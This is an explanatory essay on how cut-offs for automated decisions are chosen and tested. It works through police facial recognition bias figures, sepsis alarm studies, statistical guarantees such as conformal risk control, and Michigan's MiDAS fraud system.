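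The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software, an algorithm made by Cognitec. The test used pictures of 401 people, most of them recruited through acting and extras agencies and the rest teenage police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs, selfies and ordinary camera shots. The laboratory ran searches with them against a database of about 180,000 reference images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The database contained another picture of the same person in 3,513 searches but not in the other 3,914, where anyone the software returned was therefore a false match.

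Without a cut-off, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That is impressive, but a system without a cut-off always returns somebody, even when the person isn't there. The laboratory therefore swept the cut-off:

| Cut-off | True matches found | False-positive rate, all searches | False-positive rate, Black women | False-positive rate, White women |
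|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Here the false-positive rate is the share of searches for someone not in the database that return at least one person. Lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.75 finds another half a percentage point of the true matches but makes false matches almost five times as common. The table doesn't give the precision, which depends on how often the people police search for are in the database. If half of them are, about 97% of the searches that return someone at 0.80 would have the right person among the results. If one in twenty is, about two-thirds would.

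At a cut-off of 0.80, the false-positive rate is 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. As the cut-off rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between Black and White women shrinks from about 57 percentage points to about 10, while the ratio between their rates grows from about five to nearly a hundred. Someone could therefore make the bias sound mild or severe by choosing which measure to report. The absolute rates are more useful for deciding what to do because they show how often each cut-off produces false matches.

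The ratio of nearly a hundred is also fragile. At 0.80, the laboratory reports a false-positive rate of 0.04% for White people, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could have moved the figure) of 0.04%, and a rate of zero for White men. The estimate would equal its standard error if a single White woman had produced all of the group's false matches. One more or one fewer such woman would change the ratio greatly. The high rate for Black women is more reliable, because 60 of them took part and the standard error of 2.6 points implies a range of roughly 5% to 15%.

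Setting the cut-off at 0.90 removed the false matches in this test, but the software then found 99.0% of Asian men and 83.0% of Black men. In a murder inquiry, a missed match affects the victim's family more than the suspect.

The overall rate of 2.7% also depends on whom the laboratory tested. It recruited similar numbers of men and women and large numbers from each of three ethnic groups, whereas White men account for about 69% of the arrests in the figures it cites. Reweighting the group rates to match those arrests gives an overall false-positive rate of about 0.6% at a cut-off of 0.80. The rate for Black women is still 9.9%, so a police force that reported only the 0.6% average would be accurate but would conceal the main problem, which is the high rate for this group.

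A false match in this kind of search harms the lookalike in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the suspect's picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore counted which groups the top false matches came from when the searches had the same demographic mix as arrests. Without a cut-off, 47% were White men and 19% were Asian men. At a cut-off of 0.70, the shares were 29% and 27%, although Asian men make up only about 7% of arrests. The cut-off made false matches much rarer for everyone, but it removed a larger share of the false matches to White men than of those to Asian men.

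One of the laboratory's criteria for calling a system equitable is that differences between groups are not statistically significant. Small tests meet this criterion more easily, because the fewer people a test includes, the larger a difference has to be to count as significant. At a cut-off of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false positives. Yet the observed rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, and a test with ten times as many people might have confirmed the difference. A better criterion would set the largest acceptable difference and require a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

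### How far the test carries over to real searches

False matches could still happen at a cut-off of 0.90, even though there were none in 3,914 searches. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false matches in n independent searches is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible, which is about 0.08% here.

But the searches weren't independent. They used about ten pictures of each person, and someone who resembles a stranger in one picture probably does so in others. Counting each of the 401 people as one observation raises the limit to about 0.75%. The right limit is probably between that and the original one. At 0.80, where there were some false matches, the laboratory's standard error is about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give, so the searches were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.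 If the same holds at 0.90, the limit is about 0.3%. For Black women alone, counting each of the 60 people as one observation, a rate of nearly 5% is plausible even if there are no false matches.

The pictures were also better than many that police use. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a CCTV still may show a blurred face from above. Stored photographs can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that an official review found a sizeable portion of the custody images collected in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic face matching. Poor pictures can change the scores of both true and false matches, and the laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the cut-off for them. The 99.0% at 0.80 was therefore measured on good pictures and may be far too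 high for bad ones.

The size of the database matters as well. Every search compares the suspect's picture with every stored photograph, so each extra photograph is another chance to find a lookalike. If each comparison had the same small, independent chance q of producing a false match, the false-positive rate for a database of N photographs would be

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

The live database is about 105 times the size of the test database. By this formula, the 2.7% rate at 0.80 would rise to about 94%, so nearly every search for someone who isn't in the database would return a different person.

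That figure is close to an upper limit, because the formula assumes that every picture has the same chance of matching a stranger, which gives the largest possible rise. The differences between groups show that the chance varies. If 2.7% of the pictures were so easily confused that they matched a stranger in any large collection, and the rest never did, enlarging the database would leave the rate at 2.7%.

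The mix of people also changes. The test database had about 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of the three ethnic groups, and most false matches were with people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. If the live database has the same mix as recent arrests, it holds roughly 190,000 photographs of Black women, about six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. False matches could therefore rise much more for White men than for Black women, so the ratio between groups could be quite different in live use than in the laboratory. The live database also has repeated photographs of the same people, which add fewer lookalikes than photographs of different people would.

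The direct way to test the cut-off is to search the live database with pictures of volunteers who have never been arrested and count the false matches. Testers could degrade some of the pictures to resemble CCTV images. They could also give the lists of matches to trained officers without telling them that every match is false. The laboratory did not test human review, although the police rely on it to catch the software's mistakes.

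### Raising and lowering the police cut-off

Police leaders had early results from the laboratory more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered them to raise the cut-off enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the increase after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

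The accounts differ on the dates. Wilding and Boffey write that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the council reversed its decision the month after making it. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers a later report by the police inspectorate, dates both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024. Both accounts can be right if the council made its decision in October and told forces in November. A written parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* adds that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, then updated it in October for publication. The government published it in December. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial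 recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

In defence of the lower setting, the forces argue that leads are valuable and false matches do little harm. According to the documents, they thought the raised setting significantly reduced operational effectiveness and left "a once effective tactic" with little benefit. The Home Office points out that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that a trained operator and then an investigating officer examine each one and must look for other evidence before acting. If these checks work, the software only shows a photograph to someone who can reject it. A low cut-off is then reasonable, because a false positive wastes a few minutes while a miss may leave a rapist unidentified.

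Critics reply that the review is too unreliable to justify accepting so many false matches, and that some groups are falsely matched more often than others. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The national association of elected police and crime commissioners (APCC, 2025) said the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. It knew of no one the bias had harmed, but attributed this to luck.

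Both cases depend on whether the searches that stopped returning anyone had been returning the right person, and the figures of 56% and 14% don't settle that. In the laboratory, the system found 91.9% of the true matches even at a cut-off of 0.90. If real searches behaved in the same way and the raised setting was no higher than 0.90, at most about 15 searches in every 100 could have returned the right person at either setting. At least 40 of the 56 that used to return someone would then have returned only strangers, and the forces would have lost few useful leads. But if blurred pictures score much lower than the volunteers' portraits, many of the missing matches may have been correct.

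Police could have tested the lower setting by sampling the searches that returned someone only at that setting and counting how many had led to a confirmed identification. According to Biometric Update, inspectors reported that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from these searches and often lacked the information to judge how much they helped, which suggests that most forces could not have done this test from their records. Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey what the current cut-off is. The Home Office says the setting finds over 99% of true matches in the laboratory's test, which suggests a cut-off of 0.80 or lower.

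HMICFRS published its report in November 2026. Its press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the searches a valuable tool when officers use them appropriately and says that police have taken steps to address the bias. It also reports that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a match. This considerably weakens the forces' argument, which treats corroboration as routine. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action.

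By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. A year later, the inspectorate couldn't establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any. The absence of reports is weak evidence that there were no such arrests, because the records that might reveal them are poor. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches, but LBC reports that only two audited the correct number. Ten audited more than they had to, seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

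*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by the solicitor Iain Gould (2026), describes a case in which officers arrested the wrong person after a face match. Big Brother Watch says police held Choudhury for nine hours. The case shows that human checks can fail after a match, but a single case can't show how often they do. It is relevant to the national database's cut-off only if the match came from that database.

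The government plans to replace the software with an algorithm made by the French company Idemia. The Home Office chose it partly for its performance in the department's own test environment, and says police can use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. The inspectorate wants the new national system in place by December 2027. A better algorithm could ease the conflict by separating true matches from false ones more cleanly, but police will still have to choose a setting, and they can't use the old test to choose it.

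### Live facial recognition

Some forces also use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. A false match harms the passer-by. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, is suing the Metropolitan Police. He says that police detained him for 30 minutes in London after cameras wrongly identified him.

Police forces choose their own cut-offs for facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police raised its minimum from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024. The National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted it. South Wales Police also uses 0.64 and requires a full written rationale for going lower. Essex Police has used 55 since August 2024. It commissioned two studies of possible bias, which reached different conclusions,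 and paused its deployments to work on the software with its supplier, Corsight.

Essex's cut-off of 55 may be stricter or laxer than 0.64, because Essex uses different software and the National Physical Laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable. For the same reason, the 0.80 used in the laboratory's test of the national database doesn't show that those searches are stricter than a live system at 0.64. To find out which system is stricter, forces would have to compare error rates on the same faces and with similar watchlists. The cut-off values themselves are useful only for comparing settings of one algorithm, such as the change from 0.60 to 0.64 in London.

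POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. This is a strong result because very few of the people who walk past a camera are on the watchlist. But precision doesn't measure how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. To measure those misses, a force has to put volunteers on the watchlist and send them past the cameras.

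### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

The police example also raises the problem that a cut-off can look safe because the test happened to contain few errors. Suppose an analyst wants to find at least 90% of the fraudulent claims in a large archive and chooses the highest cut-off that catches 90% of the frauds in a sample. By chance, the sample is about as likely to overstate the catch rate as to understate it, so roughly half the time the cut-off will catch less than 90% of the frauds in the whole archive.

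*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) introduced SUPG, a method for setting cut-offs when searching large collections, such as many hours of video. In these searches, a model that needs little compute scores everything, and a person can label only a small sample. Existing methods made no allowance for chance and sometimes missed their accuracy targets badly, and a cut-off set in advance on one batch of data could fail on the next. SUPG adds a safety margin so that the cut-off meets its target with a probability the analyst chooses. The margin relies on an approximation that is good only for fairly large samples. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) applies newer statistical tools to the same problem, and its guarantees don't need that approximation. In its setting, a cheap language model handles the records it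 is confident about and passes the others to an expensive one.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, is simple enough to do by hand. It needs a loss between 0 and 1 for each test case. For face matching, the loss could be 1 if a search returns a false match and 0 if it doesn't. The tester also picks α, the highest average loss that would be acceptable. The procedure is as follows:

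1. Collect n test cases that played no part in building the score.
2. Start with a cut-off so high that the software returns nobody.
3. Lower the cut-off in small steps, and at each step calculate the average loss, R, over the test cases.
4. Keep the lowest cut-off reached before the following condition fails:

nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 test cases and an α of 5%, the left side is the number of errors plus one, divided by 1,000. A cut-off passes with 49 errors, because 50/1,000 is exactly 5%, but fails with 50, even though its observed error rate is then only just over 5%.

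The extra error stands for the next case, which the tester hasn't seen and so counts as an error. If the tester could see all 1,000 cases, including the next one, the lowest cut-off with no more than 50 errors would have an average loss of at most 5%. Counting the unseen case as an error can only make the chosen cut-off higher and the loss smaller. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its expected loss is also at most 5%.

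This argument needs two assumptions. The first is that raising the cut-off never increases the loss for any case. The number of false matches meets this condition, because a higher cut-off can only remove people from the list. Precision doesn't, because a higher cut-off can remove more true matches than false ones, so this version of the method can't guarantee a level of precision. The second assumption is that the test cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

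The laboratory's searches break the second assumption if each search counts as a case, because each volunteer had several. Treating each volunteer as one case fixes this, with the loss being the share of that volunteer's searches that returned a false match. At a cut-off of 0.80, the average loss across the 401 volunteers was 2.7%. The condition then gives 2.9%, which passes at an α of 5%, but at 0.75 it gives 13.3%, which fails. The procedure would therefore choose 0.80 from the five cut-offs in the table.

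For the 60 Black women alone, a cut-off of 0.80 gives 11.4% and fails, while 0.85 gives 2.8% and passes. A guarantee about the average person doesn't protect a group with a much higher error rate, so a tester who cares about each group has to run the procedure on each, which takes more people. With 60 volunteers, even a perfect result gives 1/61, or 1.6%, so no cut-off could pass at an α of 1%. Passing at that level would take at least 99 volunteers.

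The guarantee is also an average over repeated tests. If many police forces each followed the procedure with their own volunteers, the expected rate for new cases would be at most 5%, but an unlucky force could get a cut-off whose true rate is higher. A guarantee like SUPG's limits how often that happens, so it suits a buyer who will run only one test.

Neither guarantee would carry over from the laboratory to the national database, because searching 19 million photographs with a blurred CCTV still is not exchangeable with searching 180,000 with a sharp portrait. To get a guarantee about real searches, police would have to draw their test cases from the pictures that officers submit, establish who was in them, and repeat the test when the pictures, the database or the software changed.

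## What an untested cut-off does in use

An owner who skips these tests may still choose a good cut-off by luck, but everyday use often makes a bad one hard to spot. The mix of cases changes, the records leave out some of the rule's mistakes, acting on a prediction changes the outcome, and staff get used to the alarm. This can happen even if nobody is trying to manipulate the system.

### When the population changes

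If π is the base rate, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

For the invented benefits office's rule, T is 90% and F is 5%. If the base rate of fraud drops from 1% to 0.1%, precision falls from 15.4% to 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8%. The office then suspects about 55 honest claimants for every fraud it finds.

The office could hardly detect the change from the number of flagged claims. Out of 10,000 claims, it used to flag 585 and now flags about 509, but the number of frauds among them has dropped from 90 to 9. To notice this, the office has to record what investigators find in the flagged claims and track the precision from month to month.

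Hospitals face base rates this low. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* tested an emergency-department alarm with a cut-off of 5%. The alarm caught 76.4% of severe sepsis cases and had a false-positive rate of 4.7%, but only 5.8% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that about 0.4% of the patients had severe sepsis.

Using the formula to predict a change in precision assumes that T and F stay the same, which they may not. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm built into widely used American medical-records software. They ran it silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. At a cut-off of 25 on a 0-to-100 scale, it caught 62% of sepsis cases with a false-positive rate of 12.4%.

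Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and 7.0% of stays by patients over 69, but precision was higher for the younger group, at 22.9% compared with 13.7%. If the error rates had been the same in both groups, precision would have been about 3% for the younger patients and 27% for the older ones. The false-positive rate was 0.8% among the younger patients and 32.2% among the older ones, which more than offset the difference in base rates. A hospital whose patients were getting older could therefore see more sepsis while a smaller share of its alarms were correct.

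IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts from Epic's original model rose when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had cancelled operations and had fewer patients. Fierce Healthcare puts the increase at 43%. A hospital can't tell from the count alone whether more patients had sepsis or whether COVID-19 merely resembled it. It has to check a sample of the alerts against patients' records.

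### Errors missing from the records

Owners often learn the outcome only for cases on one side of the cut-off, a problem known as selective labels. As Coston and colleagues explain, a lender sees defaults only among applicants it approved, and a court sees re-arrests only among defendants it released.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, 200 of them from people who recently moved house. Fraud is rarer among the movers (4 of 200, or 2%) than among everyone else (40 of 800, or 5%), but the office believes the opposite, and its rule flags every mover. Investigators check the 200 flagged claims and find the four frauds. Nobody notices the other 40 frauds, so the office records them as honest claims.

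These records show fraud by 2% of movers and by none of the other claimants. A model trained on them will score movers higher and flag them again. Its true-positive rate will appear to be 100% when it is actually 9% (4 out of 44). Training the model only on the 200 investigated claims would avoid the false labels, but those claims all come from movers, so they could not contradict the rule.

Random checks below the cut-off would expose the mistake. If the office investigated 100 of the 800 unflagged claims, chosen at random, it would expect to find five frauds, a higher rate than among the flagged claims. That suggests about 40 missed frauds among all 800. With only five frauds in the sample, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 90, but even 13 would mean that the rule misses more than three-quarters of all frauds.

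These checks take staff time and put some honest people under investigation. They can cost more in other settings. A lender, for example, would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default. Coston and colleagues describe statistical alternatives, but these rely on assumptions that a random sample doesn't need. One works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Another requires something that affected only the decision, such as which of several officials happened to handle the case.

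Selective labels can also hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues cite an analysis of police stops in New York in which error rates could be equal across groups among the people officers stopped but unequal among all residents. They also report that, in lending, differences between groups looked smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

### When the action changes the outcome

In performative prediction, acting on a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. The drivers aren't trying to influence the app's score, so the problem can arise without anyone gaming a measure. Economists were studying such effects in the 1950s, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). In 2020, Perdomo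 and colleagues framed the problem in machine-learning terms by letting the choice of model affect the data the model is later used on.

A sepsis alarm can change outcomes too, by prompting early treatment. Suppose 100 patients set off the alarm, and 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody acted. If nurses respond and early treatment prevents half of these cases, 20 patients develop sepsis. The alarm's precision then appears to be 20% rather than 40%, because the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms.

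Retraining on these records can then switch the alarm off. The new model gives similar patients a 20% risk. If the hospital's cut-off is 30%, the alarm stays silent, nobody treats them early, and 40% of them develop sepsis. The next model gives similar patients a 40% risk, the alarm sounds again, and the cycle starts over.

Perdomo and colleagues proposed looking for predictions that avoid such cycles. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes their idea of performative stability as a fixed point, where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on them. With a cut-off of 30%, the patients in the example have no stable prediction, because a prediction of 30% or more leads to treatment and a 20% rate of sepsis, while a lower one leads to no treatment and a 40% rate. With a cut-off of 15%, a prediction of 20% is stable, because the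 alarm sounds, nurses treat the patients, and 20% develop sepsis.

But a stable prediction can still be the wrong one for the decision. A doctor considering treatment needs to know the 40% risk without treatment. Coston and colleagues similarly warn that a child welfare model that learns from past outcomes, without accounting for the help families received after an investigation, will steer investigators away from families who would benefit from being investigated. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* rejects the search for stable points altogether and argues that institutions should keep responding to the changes their predictions cause.

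A hospital that ran a silent trial before launch can spot the effect by comparing the trial's results with those after launch. If precision falls from 40% to 20% and the total number of sepsis cases also falls, the alarm may well be working. If the total stays the same, the hospital should look for another explanation for the lower precision.

The bias can also go the other way. Hospitals often identify sepsis from their records partly by looking for orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. If an alarm leads a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't need them, the false alarm may be recorded as correct. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this may have inflated the accuracy it measured for the updated Epic model. It found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals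 introduced the model, which is some reassurance. The same definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, so a patient whose sepsis was missed by both the alarm and the doctors is counted as not having it.

### When staff adapt to the alarm

Staff who hear too many false alarms may start ignoring them (alert fatigue). Suppose an alarm catches 60 of 100 patients with sepsis and nurses respond to 90% of alarms, so 54 patients get attention. The hospital lowers the cut-off to catch 80, but the extra false alarms reduce the response rate to 50%, and only 40 patients get attention. A threshold sweep would show sensitivity rising from 60% to 80% but miss the drop in patients who get attention, because it counts every alarm as answered.

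The apparent burden of false alerts depends on how researchers count them. The Epic model calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, they found about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions throughout the stay and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found about 24. They thought hospitals probably couldn't sustain this rate in routine care.

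Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a few hours. Tuttle and colleagues modelled an eight-hour mute and measured its effect on the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Muting reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this is because an early false alarm can silence later alerts, just when the patient is becoming ill. Staff didn't see the system's alerts during the study, so the preprint can't show how often tired nurses ignore an alarm. Wong and colleagues found in 2026 that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts in four health systems, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

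The opposite problem is over-reliance, where staff accept the system's output without checking it properly. It is harder to detect, because an official who agrees with the computer may have checked the case carefully or not at all. The system's owner can test for over-reliance by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many staff reject. Recording how staff respond to each alarm would reveal alarm fatigue.

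### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at a recommended cut-off on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. That works out to a false-positive rate of about 17% and a precision of 12%. The model's AUC in the paper was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

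Epic replied that the researchers had used the wrong cut-off. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argues that doctors and ward nurses should have a higher cut-off, which produces fewer false positives, and that the lower one suits a rapid response team. Epic is right that the best cut-off depends on who acts on the score and how. But a higher cut-off can't catch more patients, so it wouldn't address the criticism that the model missed two-thirds of the cases.

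Epic also told MedCity News (2021) that the model helped clinicians intervene early, and pointed to a Colorado preprint in which it was more accurate than the hospital system's existing warning score. Part of the dispute was about how Epic defined sepsis. It used billing codes, and critics argued that the model had therefore learned which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers agreed in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but thought its definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

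A later study suggests that the score partly reflected what doctors already suspected, so some of its alarms may have given them little new information. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the original model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, which is a sign that a doctor already suspects infection.

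Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a newer consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study covers 227,091 stays and emergency visits in four health systems. For each system, they found the cut-off at which the new model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

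| Health system | Base rate | Cut-off | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new model was better than the original everywhere. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the original caught the same share of cases as the new model, its precision was only 7% to 14%. The 2021 results are therefore a poor guide to version 2.

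The right cut-off varied widely between hospital systems. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommends 25 for a hospital's first evaluation. In the 2026 study, a cut-off of 25 would have caught less than 60% of the cases at Michigan and more than 60% in the other three systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients, so the same score could mean different things in different places, and a hospital could not assume that another's cut-off would suit its own patients.

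The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The study left them out on Epic's guidance, because the model can't score them reliably. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the alarm caught at most 42% of the cases there.

The number of cases an alarm misses also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. They counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under the consensus definition and 2,366 under the one that American regulators use to judge hospital quality. Under the consensus definition, Youden's method gave a cut-off of 9, which caught 82.4% of the cases with a precision of 11.4%.

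None of these figures shows whether acting on the alarm saves lives, and Wong and colleagues didn't design their 2026 study to find out. They advise hospitals to test the model locally and to have staff teams or bedside nurses separate true alarms from false ones.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for fraud in unemployment claims and penalised people for it. It ran fixed rules that the state's unemployment agency had written, and it didn't estimate a probability of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* explains how it worked:

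1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency.
2. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it made a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also denied doing anything wrong on purpose.
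4. It sent a demand for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, it began intercepting tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish wages.

MiDAS's rule used a discrepancy and a deadline as its cut-offs. The rule was meant to identify intentional fraud, but according to the court, MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent.

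The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes a case in which silence was a poor proxy for guilt. Teddy Broe told the agency that its messages had gone to an online account he no longer used because his benefits had ended. The agency assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and intercepted his tax refunds. It later decided in his favour and returned the money.

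The discrepancies could also be artificial, because the agency sometimes averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging makes it look as if she earned about $460 every week, including the seven for which she truthfully reported no wages.

The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and then reviewed those made since October 2013. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed:

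| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Some accounts give an error rate of 93% for the automatic findings. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had looked at 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), after reviewing about half of the cases that had some staff involvement, the agency attributes 72% of the reversals among them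 to averaged wages. It reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct.

The review also covered only people the agency had accused. It can't show how many frauds MiDAS missed, because nobody took a random sample of the other claims.

Sending cases to investigators didn't prevent a high error rate. The error rate for those cases was lower, at 44%, but it's unclear how much the investigators helped, since the cases they received may have differed from the rest. The district court found that staff could make fraud findings using the same rules as MiDAS, and those rules required a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't reply. Staff who followed the rules couldn't catch mistakes in them. CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each of the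 computer's decisions but need a manager's approval to disagree with one, which makes agreeing easier than objecting.

The agency could have discovered the problem by reviewing 20 randomly chosen automatic findings before it collected any money. About 17 of them would have failed the standard it later applied.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages if they proved that the state had taken their property without due process. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a separate federal case, Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law. Michigan has since banned fraud findings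 based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### When an untested cut-off does little harm

An untested cut-off is fairly safe if the action is minor and reversible and somebody checks the result. MiDAS could have used the same discrepancies to prompt a phone call from an official who was free to drop the case. Many calls would have been unnecessary, but each would have taken only a few minutes, and the official's notes would have shown how often the rule was wrong.

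An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake in time. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the state case, protested soon after the agency's finding in December 2014, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund the following June. It withdrew the finding in September and eventually returned the money it had taken. For a household without savings, repayment can come too late to prevent a missed rent payment.

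Small amounts of staff time also add up. If a nurse spends two minutes on each sepsis alert and 24 alerts are false for every true one, each true alert takes 50 minutes of nursing time. That may be worthwhile if the true alerts lead to earlier treatment, but the hospital needs to count the alerts to know how much time they take.

Misses need a safeguard too, such as nurses' usual rounds, which can still find a patient the alarm missed. If the hospital cuts back on rounds because it has an alarm, a badly placed cut-off can delay that patient's treatment, even if false alarms are harmless.

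## What happens when a system is optimised to pass a cut-off

### Selection on its own

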